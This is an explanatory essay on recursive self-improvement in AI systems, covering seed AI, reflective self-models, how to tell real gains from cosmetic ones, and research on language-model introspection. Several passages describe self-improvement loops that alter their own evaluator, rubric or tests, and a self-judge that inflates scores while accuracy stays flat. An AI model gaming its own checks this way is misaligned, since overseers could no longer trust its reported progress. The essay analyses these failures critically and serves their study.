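# What a Self-Improving AI Needs: Self-Representation, Diagnosis of Bottlenecks, and Proof of Real Gains

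## What does a self-improving system have to be able to do?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could improve itself, and that each improvement would make it better at making the next. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and he called the likely result an "intelligence explosion". Decades later, Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the field in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* and still knew of no working program of this kind.

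Language models that write code have since led to a rush of attempts. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched a preprint archive for the phrase and its close variants. They found 173 papers up to 17 October 2026, 106 of which had appeared since 1 September. In 114 of the 173, the researchers had built a loop, run it and reported an experiment on the result. These counts don't show whether any of the systems meets Yampolskiy's requirement that a system get better at improving itself.

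Most of this work uses "self-improving" in a looser sense, to mean that a system uses its own outputs to propose, test and retain changes to itself. What counts as "itself" varies. Of the 90 studies whose authors call their own system recursively self-improving, Chen and colleagues count 52 that modify part of the system running the improvement loop, 25 that modify a component the system later uses, and 13 that improve a separate target.

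A system that improves itself on purpose seems to need three capabilities. It must represent its own workings to identify what it could change. It must be able to use an observed limit on its performance to work out a specific change. It must also distinguish real improvements from changes that only look like improvements.

### One round of the loop

*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple self-improvement loop. The system is an agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, the code, prompts, memory and tools that let the model act on a computer. Only the harness changes, while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay frozen. The researchers split their benchmark tasks at random into two roughly equal halves and give the loop access to only one half.

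At the start of each round, the agent attempts the tasks in the open half with its current harness, the parent, and an evaluator records scores, error messages and a trace of the agent's steps. A language model, the proposer, then reads this record and the code changes from earlier rounds, and has to decide what caused the agent's failures. Suppose the agent often declares a job finished although one of its commands has failed, which Yu and colleagues class as premature completion. The proposer might respond with a completion gate, a few lines of code that stop the agent from finishing until its commands have run successfully. It proposes five candidate harnesses per round, and a memory file lists in advance which tasks each edit should repair.

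Another language model, the selector, screens the candidates before any of them are run. Those that pass attempt the same tasks as the parent. The selector then weighs each candidate's score against its complexity, its fit to one narrow domain and the risk that it breaks something that used to work. Either one candidate replaces the parent, or the parent goes into the next round unchanged. The main experiments ran for ten rounds.

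The proposer is called the improver, meaning the part of a system that proposes changes, and the promotion rule is the rule the selector uses to decide. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, has a much stricter promotion rule: it would adopt a change only after proving mathematically that the change helps. The development signal is the set of scores that guide the loop's choices. An audit is an evaluation that played no part in those choices, and here it uses the closed half of the tasks. The development signal and the audit can give very different results. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests while the robot never succeeded at the task itself.

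### What can change, and what lasts

The loop above edits harness code, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Other loops edit other things, and some of those edits are lost when the task ends.

| What changes | Example | Does it last beyond one task? |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | The model rereads a draft and corrects it | No |
| Prompt or memory | The system adds a note about a past failure | Yes, while the system keeps the note |
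| Harness code | The system adds a completion gate | Yes |
| Training data | The system writes new examples and filters them | Yes, but it affects behaviour only after a training run |
| Weights | The system trains on those examples | Yes |
| The improver | The system rewrites the proposer's instructions | Yes, and it alters how later changes come about |

Chen and colleagues call the first row a task-local correction, the next four persistent changes and the last a structural change. They add a fourth kind, the criterion change, in which the loop alters its own evaluator or its definition of success. Scores from before and after such a change are not on the same scale, so they can rise even if the system hasn't improved. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of these report no fixed outside reference. Only 4 of the 90 are limited to task-local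 corrections.

A change can last without being useful. For example, an agent may keep a note in memory but never act on it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore requires more evidence for claims about a successor system. The successor must inherit the change and use it, and the gain must remain when the new system is tested afresh.

Many writers reserve the word "recursive" for changes to the improver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses "self-evolution" for changes that a system generates from experience and retains, and "recursive self-improvement" only where the system also revises its improver. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system that acts better from a procedure that teaches better. Either can happen without the other. A fixed improver can keep producing better agents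 for some time, and a better improver can produce smaller and smaller gains because the agent it works on is already near its ceiling.

### The older idea of a seed AI

The requirements predate language models. In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, coined the term "seed AI" for an AI that would help develop itself. His short definition was an AI that "understands its own source code, and is capable of rewriting that source ...". In November 1999 a correspondent on a mailing list quoted this definition and asked what it could mean for a program to understand anything. In his reply, *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) pointed to a section of his design notes called "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing".

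*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, and divided the growth of self-understanding into four "epochs".

1. The AI can rewrite code only in ways that leave the algorithm alone, as an optimising compiler does when it makes a program run faster. Yudkowsky did not count this as understanding in any real sense.
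2. The AI has simple beliefs about what a piece of code is for. It could see, for instance, what two differently built versions of the same data structure have in common.
3. The AI can connect a simple internal measure of usefulness, such as how fast it retrieves a concept, to the specific algorithm responsible. It could then invent and test a replacement.
4. The AI has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system, and can trace a line from that concept through its own thinking down to source code and stored data.

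The second epoch corresponds to the requirement for self-representation, and the third to the requirement for a link between a limit and a change. Yudkowsky gave much less attention to the remaining requirement, telling a real gain from an apparent one. He did warn that an AI that can invent algorithms may not invent good ones, and that even at the fourth epoch its inventions may not improve on what the programmers had built. He also expected an immature seed AI to work on small parts of itself, using clear-cut performance metrics that its programmers supplied, much as a harness loop does in 2026.

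A wiki page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes the self-understanding requirement as knowledge of the "purpose, syntax and architecture" of the system's own programming. Purpose is probably the hardest of these to recover from the code alone. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem with evolved harnesses, which contain the edits that survived but may not show why the proposer made each one, what failure it was meant to fix or how it performed in testing. An improver that has only the harness may repeat old attempts or rewrite a component without knowing what it was for. They address this with the memory file in the paper's title, which stores the reason, predicted effect and measured effect of each edit, organized by the problem each edit addressed.

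Yudkowsky granted that evolution had reached general intelligence with no such understanding, so it remains open whether a self-improving system needs it.

### Utility, speed and adaptability

A claim that a child is better than its parent can mean at least three things.

A system's utility is its expected score on a stated range of tasks at a fixed budget. This definition follows Chen and colleagues, who write it as *u*(*s*) for a system *s*. Each part of it excludes a way of cheating. The expected score is the average over many runs, so a single good run does not count. The stated range includes every task the claim is about, and may be much wider than the tasks used in the self-improvement loop. The fixed budget gives parent and child the same time, computing power and number of attempts.

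Speed measures the resources that a system needs to reach a fixed score. If a child matches its parent's 80 per cent with half the computation, it is twice as fast. Both utility and speed can be read from a plot of score against budget. Utility is the score at a given budget, and speed depends on the budget needed to reach a given score. The curves of parent and child can cross, because a child that checks its work at length may score higher than its parent when computation is plentiful and lower when it is scarce. Claims about utility should therefore state the budget, and claims about speed the target score.

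Adaptability is how quickly a system learns a new kind of task. One can measure it by the practice needed to reach a given score, or by the score after a given amount of practice. The transfer experiments of Yu and colleagues come close to the second measure. They evolved a harness on three text-classification datasets, then moved it to eight others for ten more rounds. Its starting score there was 72.92 out of 100. The score rose to 74.12 when the improver inherited only the harness, and to 77.92 when the improver also inherited the memory of past edits. The gap was wider when they changed the language model instead of the data. From a shared start of 68.41 on workplace tasks, the score rose to 73.42 with the harness alone and to 84.75 with both harness and memory. Each of these figures comes from one complete run of the loop, so their exact values are not very reliable.

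The choice of measure can also change which improver looks better. In another of the classification comparisons, an improver that started from the original, unevolved harness gained 3.40 points on the new data, while one that started with the inherited harness and memory gained only 2.20. The second still finished ahead, at 73.60 against 72.00, because it had started higher.

Yampolskiy offers an older classification that cuts across this one. He separates gains in efficiency, where a program solves the same problems faster or with less memory, from gains in quality, where its solutions contain fewer errors or come closer to the optimum. A pure efficiency gain is easy to verify because the outputs stay the same, so one only has to check that they match and measure the time or memory used. A quality gain changes the outputs, so someone has to judge whether the new ones are better. For quality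 gains, Yampolskiy requires that the algorithm remain "functionally equivalent" from generation to generation. Since fewer errors mean different outputs, he presumably means that the program still does the same job. He further divides efficiency gains into linear ones, between algorithms of the same complexity class, and fundamental ones, which move to a class where the work grows more slowly with problem size.

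He also ranks systems by how deep their self-modification goes. The lowest level is modification without improvement. The next is ordinary self-improvement, which tunes a program but rarely replaces its basic algorithm and soon meets diminishing returns. His example is an optimiser applied to its own code, which might run 20 per cent faster after the first pass and 3 per cent faster after the second, then stop improving after a few more. The highest level is recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better than the last at producing new versions. A system that engineers a faster kind of memory would qualify, but one that only adds hardware, such as by buying more memory, would not, because it performs better without becoming better at improving itself.

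Yampolskiy doubts that "improvement" has a clear meaning for general-purpose systems. He argues that every change makes a system better in some areas and worse in others, and he asks how one would rank a program that is better at chess against one that is better at poker. Fixing the range of tasks in the definition of utility gives an answer, but that answer depends on the chosen mix of chess and poker.

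### Cosmetic changes

A cosmetic change alters a system's form or its score without making it more useful, faster or more adaptable. A change can be cosmetic for six reasons: it has no effect on behaviour, the score rose by luck, the self-improvement loop picked the highest of many noisy scores, the change exploited a flaw in the test, the gain is too narrow to matter, or the change made something else worse.

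Yampolskiy's example of a change that doesn't affect behaviour is a computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection. Improvement loops make a milder version of this kind of change by accident. In one run of *Regimes* (2026), a loop tested on questions about long chat histories, the system accepted five changes to its prompts that added text without improving accuracy.

A difference between two noisy scores can look like an improvement by chance. In one of their classification comparisons, Yu and colleagues found that the full memory beat the next-best condition by 0.20 points, with one run of the loop per condition. That gap is too small to support any conclusion. They therefore repeated their coding experiment with ten independently evolved harnesses. The memory beat the harness alone in nine of the ten, by 2.36 points on average, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

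A loop that selects proposals by their scores tends to overestimate its progress, because the highest scores are partly luck. Chen and colleagues work out the effect for a loop that scores the parent and 99 proposals, all exactly as capable as the parent, and accepts each proposal that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the loop will accept about four proposals and report a gain of 2.5 times the standard deviation of the errors. If that standard deviation is 2 points, the reported gain is 5 points, but a fresh audit would on average find zero. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) documents similar overestimates in real loops built on Qwen language models and in the validation scores of two established prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2.

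When a test rewards the wrong thing, repeating it does not help. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed flat. Judges from other model families accepted the same kind of false answers, so consulting one would not have exposed the problem.

The evolved text-classification harness made a real but narrow gain. It improved by at least 2.75 points on held-out examples from its original datasets, but on the new suite it started at 72.92, below the unevolved seed harness's 75.72. The narrowness matters only if someone will use the system beyond the original data.

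A self-improving system can also raise its score by using more compute. A child that answers every question five times and returns the most common answer will often score higher than its parent, but it uses about five times as much compute, and the parent might have done as well with the same budget. Comparing the two at equal budgets would show whether the child is better, but only 33 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined report a baseline whose budget matches that of the loop.

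## What must a system represent about itself?

Self-representation looks like the easiest of the three capabilities to supply, because a program can read its own source code. Yet the improver in the study by Yu and colleagues did better when it also had a memory of the reasons for past edits, which code alone may not show. A self-description can contain much more than code, and its contents determine what a system can find out about its own failures. Four levels are worth separating:

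1. The text is the system's code, prompts and stored numbers, taken as a string of symbols.
2. A map lists the system's components and shows what each one passes to the others.
3. A functional model adds what each component is for, meaning what it should produce from what it receives.
4. A predictive model adds how the whole system would behave if a component changed.

A system can reach a higher level without reaching every lower one. For example, a record of past experiments might let it predict the effect of an edit even if nobody has worked out what the edited part is for.

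### One failure at four levels

Suppose an agent answers questions about a company's records. Its planner breaks a request into steps, its retriever fetches documents, and its tool-caller runs programs such as a calculator. Someone asks what the Lisbon office spent on travel in March. The planner decides to find the invoices and then add them up. The retriever returns only five of the eight invoices, so the total is too low even though the tool-caller adds them correctly.

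| Description | What the agent can work out with it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The number 5 occurs in the code, and the code has not changed since last week | Which component uses that number |
| Map | The total came from the tool-caller, which got its invoices from the retriever, which got its query from the planner | Which of the three went wrong |
| Functional model | The retriever should return every matching invoice and returned five of eight, while the tool-caller did its job | Whether a higher limit would make the agent better |
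| Predictive model | With a limit of 20 this total would be right, but other answers would take longer and draw on more irrelevant documents | Whether the prediction is true, until someone tests it |

A skilled programmer could read the code and see that the 5 is a limit on documents. In doing so, the programmer would build part of the map and the functional model from the text. The text may contain enough information for this, but somebody or something has to interpret it.

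The functional model also depends on a way to check each component's output. Here the agent needs an independent count of the invoices, such as one from an index of the archive. Without it, the agent could state the retriever's purpose but not detect that three invoices were missing.

### Why a copy of the code explains so little

A program can always get hold of its own text. The logician Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938 as part of his work on computable functions. Take any program *Q* with two inputs, *x* and *y*. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program *p* which, for every *y*, does what *Q* would do if its first input were the text of *p*:

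*p*(*y*) = *Q*(*p*, *y*)

A programmer can therefore write *Q* as if *x* were the program's own source code, and the theorem supplies a program for which this is true.

In the simplest case, *Q* ignores *y* and returns *x*. The resulting *p* prints its own text, and programmers call such a program a quine. An English version looks like this:

Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

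An instruction can make anyone who follows it write out the instruction itself, if it uses the same words once as a command and once as quoted material. A program that does this stores only half of itself and rebuilds the whole from that half, which avoids an endless series of copies within copies.

A quine has perfect access to its own text, but the text doesn't specify what would count as a better program or which line to change. Hartley Rogers's version of the theorem applies more directly to self-modification. For any mechanical procedure that rewrites programs, some program computes the same thing after the rewriting as before, so no fixed rewriting rule can change what every program computes, let alone improve it. This limit is mild, because the exception may be a useless program that never produces an output, and the rewriting might still make a program faster.

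A program gains something from access to its own text when it can act on what it finds there. The research page *Machine Self-Reference* gives an example involving control structures, which are ways of building programs out of other programs. Self-reference and the "if-then-else" branch are together enough to build every control structure, but neither can replace the other.

### Causal connection

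Brian Cantwell Smith wanted programs whose self-descriptions affected what they did. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith (1982) pointed out that any general-purpose computer can run a model of any other computer, including itself, without affecting its own operation. He compared this to a canoeist who capsizes and works out afterwards that he should have leaned downstream. The insight is worthless if he paddles the same way next time, and he couldn't have reached it without remembering what he was doing just before he fell in. A system's self-description must likewise draw on its actual behaviour and be able to change it.

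Smith built a programming language, 3-Lisp, to meet both requirements. Programs normally run under an interpreter, another program that carries out their instructions. In most languages a program cannot inspect its interpreter, so it cannot determine, for example, what started the current procedure. 3-Lisp has special procedures that run at the interpreter's level. Each receives the expression the interpreter was working on, the environment (a list of variables and their values) and the continuation (what remains to be done with the result). It can inspect or alter these and then let the program resume.

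The 3-Lisp interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, which needs its own interpreter, and so on without end. Smith defined the language as this infinite tower of interpreters and then showed that a finite machine can implement it.

Maes gives a small example of such a procedure in *Computational reflection*. A program has to divide *x* by *y*, but *y* may have no value, which would normally cause an error. A reflective procedure looks for *y* in the environment, sets it to 1 if it has no value, and lets the division continue. If *x* is 36, the answer is 36 when *y* is missing and 3 when *y* is 12.

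Maes defines a reflective system as one that reasons about itself in a "causally connected" way. A representation is causally connected to a thing if a change in either produces a corresponding change in the other. Her example is a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves.

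The invoice agent could have both connected and unconnected descriptions of itself. Suppose the retriever reads its limit from a settings file each time it searches. The file then gives the true limit, and changing it from 5 to 20 changes the next search. A design document that gives the limit as 10 is unconnected. It is wrong about the agent, and correcting it would not change the agent.

3-Lisp secures the connection by using the interpreter that runs a program as the description that the program can inspect. Maes calls this procedural reflection. Its drawback is that the same code must run efficiently and be easy to reason about, and these aims often conflict. The alternative, declarative reflection, describes the system in separate statements, such as a limit on how long it may take. These can be easier to reason with, but something must make the system obey them, and Maes considered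 it an open question how far this was achievable. A line in an agent's prompt stating that the agent always checks its work has the same weakness, because it is true only if the language model complies.

Causal connection makes a self-description accurate and gives edits to it real effects, but those effects may be bad. It also doesn't supply an account of a program's purpose. Smith and des Rivières (1983) list this among 3-Lisp's limitations in the *3-LISP Reference Manual*. A 3-Lisp procedure has very full access to a program's text and running state, but it can work out the program's general method only by sifting through trivial details of spelling and syntax, and it gets no account of what the program was trying to do.

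### Models of what each part is for

In the 1990s Eleni Stroulia and Ashok Goel of the Georgia Institute of Technology developed self-models organised around purpose. They took a language for describing how physical devices work and adapted it to describe problem-solving programs.

A task is a job that the program does, and the model specifies its input, its output and the relation that should hold between them. A route-planning task, for instance, takes in a start and a destination and outputs a path, which should lead from the start to the destination. A method is a way of doing a task. It divides the task into ordered subtasks and specifies when the method applies. Subtasks are divided further until a single piece of code can carry out each one. Knowledge covers the kinds of object that the program has information about and the relations between them.

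Stroulia and Goel, in *Learning Problem-Solving Concepts by Reflecting on Problem Solving*, applied this to Router, a path planner with two methods, one using a map of the area and the other using memories of earlier routes. Router has no description of its own reasoning. A second program, Autognostic, contains a model of that reasoning, follows Router's work step by step and changes Router when something goes wrong. Stroulia and Goel treat the two programs as one reflective system, although they, not Autognostic, built the model.

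Goel continued this research with William Murdock. *Meta-case-based reasoning* (Murdock and Goel, 2008) describes agents that contain models of their own tasks, methods and knowledge. A program called REM (Reflective Evolutionary Mind) runs these agents and adapts them as the demands on them change. Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program that reasons about its own failures, belongs to the same broad tradition.

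### A robot that could not reach its box

The clearest published case of a repair through such a model involves a robot called Reflecs. Its designers had entered it in a 1993 robotics competition, where it had to move scattered boxes to one part of an office. In *Evaluating a PSM specification language in Adaptive Design*, Stroulia and Goel connected Reflecs to Autognostic and simulated one part of the job, reaching a box.

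The robot approaches the box by repeating a short cycle. It reads its own position and uses lasers to locate nearby objects. One component, move-to-goal, produces a vector pointing towards the box. Another, static-object avoidance, produces a vector pointing away from nearby objects. A third, synthesis, combines the two vectors to determine how the robot moves.

In the simulation, the robot approached the box and then began to move back and forth in small steps. The box was both the robot's goal and a nearby object, so one component moved the robot toward it while the other moved it away.

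Autognostic could use its model to detect the problem in two ways. First, according to the model, each cycle should produce a movement clearly greater than zero, and this stopped happening near the box. Second, the purpose of move-to-goal in the model is to help the robot make progress, so when that component ran twice in a row with identical inputs, Autognostic could conclude that the robot wasn't making progress.

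Autognostic then traced the fault backwards. The missing movement should have come from synthesis, but synthesis had not run because, under the model, it can run only if the two incoming vectors are not equal and opposite. Autognostic could either replace synthesis with a component that handles opposite vectors, perhaps by adding a random nudge, or change one of the components that supply the vectors.

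Autognostic chose to change a supplier because it had a replacement available. The model lists static-object avoidance as one version of a more general avoidance task, along with another version that avoids only objects the robot's records classify as obstacles. The records did not classify the box as an obstacle, so when Autognostic swapped the components and resumed the run, the robot reached the box.

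Stroulia and Goel had Autognostic keep both the original component and the modified one, because the original is more efficient when the robot doesn't have to handle objects. The original remains the default, and the modified design is labeled with the failure it fixes. If a similar failure occurs, the robot can switch designs without repeating the diagnosis.

This is one episode in simulation, and the human designers had done much of the work in advance. They had met the same problem before the competition, rejected the random nudge and written the avoidance component that Autognostic later selected. Autognostic's contribution was to trace the failure to a place where that component would help. It did not predict that the swap would succeed. The model implied that a different avoidance component could stop the two vectors from cancelling, but it was not clear that the robot would reach the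 box until the run resumed. The Gödel machine, by contrast, would need a formal description of itself from which it could prove beforehand that a change would help.

Stroulia and Goel also tested Router over a longer series of problems. They generated 150 route-planning problems and recorded how Router handled them. They then drew three training sequences of 40 problems from the 150 and used each in two experiments. In one, Autognostic received the shortest path whenever Router had failed to find it. In the other, Autognostic received the path that took the fewest search steps to produce. After each training sequence, the modified Router retried all 150 problems.

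Router showed a statistically significant improvement in all six experiments, on a test that compares the number of problems handled better with the number handled worse. It could also solve more problems than before because it had learned new facts from the answers it received. However, the 150 test problems included those used in training, and Router stores past routes in memory, so some of the improvement may have come from remembered answers. Most of the changes added to or corrected Router's knowledge of the area, and changes to how it reasoned were rare.

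### Is a full self-model too large?

Maes gives two reasons why no system can hold a complete model of itself. A representation never contains everything about the thing it represents, and a system that modifies itself must leave some kernel unchanged to keep running. Smith similarly observes that a process examining its own machinery always relies on other machinery to do so, just as people who interrupt a conversation to define a disputed word have to use other words. A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code, is not a counterexample because it doesn't reproduce the state of the running machine or the world around it.

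Even a partial model can take a lot of time to use. Stroulia and Goel timed a robot in five simulated worlds with randomly placed obstacles. A step took 3.44 seconds on average when Autognostic checked the robot's internal processing at every step, and 0.08 seconds when it monitored only the robot's progress from outside. In the faster arrangement, Autognostic switches to detailed checking after it detects a repeating pattern of movement. It then runs the task in slow motion to find the cause, and returns to outside monitoring after the repair.

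The best reply to the objection is that repair rarely requires a complete model. Autognostic's model of the robot described each component's purpose and how information flowed between components. It did not need to include the lasers' electronics or the components' code, because the fault lay in how the components interacted. If the fault had been inside the laser software, Autognostic could have traced it to that component but no further.

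The right level of detail depends on the intended change. Maes compares three descriptions of the same Lisp interpreter. The briefest treats the interpreter as a single unit, so a program can add steps before or after it but cannot alter how it works inside. A longer one shows how the interpreter handles each type of expression, and a program can use it to change the rule for finding a variable's value. A third describes registers and memory addresses, which suits changes to speed and memory use. A more detailed description can also omit or obscure something that a briefer one shows. The longer description leaves out the continuation, which the briefest one includes, and the register description hides the interpreter's recursive structure.

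Stroulia and Goel found that several models of Router could all be correct but differ in how useful they were for repair. If a model specifies too little about what a component should produce, Autognostic may be unable to tell whether the system could have produced the desired answer. If the model's components are too large, Autognostic traces the fault to something too complex to fix. If the model leaves out the faulty element, the diagnosis will fail. Partial models can therefore work, but only if whoever writes them anticipates roughly where the faults will be, or the system has some way to add detail when a diagnosis gets stuck.

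### Does it go out of date?

A self-improving system also changes, so a description of itself that was accurate last week may be wrong today. Causal connection prevents this for the parts of the description that the system runs on. For example, Autognostic steps through its model of itself to decide which piece of code to run next, so when it edits the order of tasks in the model, its behaviour changes too.

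Statements of purpose are harder to keep current. Someone might rewrite the invoice agent's retriever to return summaries but leave its description in the functional model as "returns full documents." The agent would run normally with the false description in place.

A system can detect some errors in its components, or in its model of them, by checking whether each component's output satisfies the relation stated in the model. If an output violates that relation and the final answer is also bad, the component is a likely cause. If the final answer is acceptable, Stroulia and Goel take the violation as a sign that the model may be wrong, and the system can revise its description of the task. This works only for statements that the system checks, and it requires an independent judgment that the answer was acceptable.

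The repair process can also go out of date. Stroulia and Goel note that repair is itself a reasoning task, so the same language could describe it, and a system might use that description to work out why a repair had failed. The improver would then have a model of itself, but their experiments applied the method only to the systems Autognostic was repairing.

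## How well do present AI systems know their own workings?

The invoice agent in the earlier example could find its limit of five documents by opening a settings file. Suppose instead the retriever had returned all eight invoices, but the language model had misread a 7 as a 1 on one of them. The total would again be too low, but no line of text would contain the cause.

Present agents consist of a harness and a model with its weights. The harness is text, which the model can read, search and rewrite. The model uses its weights to read, plan and code, so they hold most of the agent's capability, but it can't usefully read them as text. The weights file for Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, contains about 70 billion numbers without names or comments. Many companies don't release the weights of their best models, so an agent that calls one of these models over the internet can't open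 its weights file at all.

A model might still know something about itself without reading the file. As it processes text, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers call a model's ability to report on its activations or tendencies "introspection." An agent dealing with the misread invoice would ideally report that it was unsure of the digit, predict that the total would be wrong, and locate what in the network caused the misreading. There is some evidence that models can make such reports and predictions, but very little that they can locate causes.

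### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised the now-standard test of self-prediction. If a model has access to itself that outsiders lack, it should predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same evidence. They asked questions such as what the second character of a model's answer to a given prompt would be, then ran the prompt separately to check. They fine-tuned (trained further) one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and another on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on sets of prompts not used in training.

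Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off near 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. The skill depended on training, since GPT-4o had scored only 32.6 per cent on itself beforehand, about the same as always guessing the most common answer.

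The researchers next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change. On prompts where its behaviour had shifted, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Half of what Maes meant by causal connection is that a system's self-description changes when the system does, and this result is a weak version of that half.

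Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second character. That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also limit how much self-prediction can help with repair, because a model can predict its answer this way without knowing how it produces that answer. The researchers concede that anyone who wants to know what the model would do can run it. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o on a fault of more practical interest, whether Llama would abandon an answer when someone asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

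Later studies disagree about whether the advantage is real. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training may differ in how well they predict each other for reasons unrelated to introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation. They asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words, and the models did no better than when judging the temperature of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that any reader can infer the temperature from the text.

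*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the cross-training test on a more useful question, whether a given change to a prompt would change the model's answer. Training on this question helped both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, even on prompts from a new source. But after training on data about the other model, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different method and reached the opposite conclusion. A model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than explanations written by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in frontier models, though skill at one such task does not simply carry over to another.

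This dispute matters less than it might seem for a self-improving system, because the improver can be a separate model. If an outsider predicts an agent as well as the agent does, the system can use either. A null result still removes a reason to expect a model's account of itself to contain information missing from its logs. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training a model to predict itself also changes its behaviour. Scoring its predictions against its old behaviour therefore overstates its self-knowledge, and the fair comparison is with what the model does after training.

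### Noticing a change inside itself

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced experiments in which a researcher puts a known state into a model and asks the model about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept of dust. Lindsey told the model that an experimenter might inject a thought, added the vector to the model's activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

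A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection, named the concept, and reported the injection before using the word. The last condition was needed because the model could otherwise have inferred the concept by reading its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent.

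Lindsey also injected the vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The rate of yes answers did not rise, so the injections don't seem to make the model say yes to anything. A more serious limit is that the model had been told what to look for, while real faults come without such a warning. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested that it recognised the injection.

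The basic finding has held up in other models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reproduced it in a Qwen and a Llama model, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. Those models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests why a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept. In Gemma 3 27B, features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model say it detects no injection. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

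That study also shows how much the result depends on training and wording. Before post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of trials without one, and about equally often in trials with one. Post-training removed the false alarms but may also have hidden some of the model's ability to detect injections. When the researchers disabled the direction in the activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training can also help more directly. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights named injected concepts that had not appeared in its training.

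The main dispute is over what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but injected nothing into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original test, but they also labelled many of the new trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore detect only that something is odd, without being able to tell whether the prompt or the activations were manipulated.

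Singh and colleagues compare introspection with reflection in programming languages such as 3-Lisp, and ask whether a model has descriptions of its own states or only uses those states. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could pass the injection test without any such description. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell the two cases apart.

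A general alarm would still be useful to a self-improving system, especially if it also gave a location. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. The model answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time when the disturbance entered at the first layer, but only 37.7 per cent when it entered six layers later, compared with 11.1 per cent expected by chance. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations from outside, which was right 99.1 per cent of the time for first-layer disturbances.

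The trace that the probe used was present almost from the start. Early in training, the probe already scored 98.3 per cent while the model's own answers were at chance. Even in a network with random weights, the probe scored 37.2 per cent. The model is therefore reporting a trace that is easy to detect, and its success doesn't imply that it can inspect the rest of its computation. It also gives a location in the input, whereas repairing the weights would require a location in the network. The disturbances in all these experiments came from outside, unlike the model's own mistakes.

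### The part that can reach words

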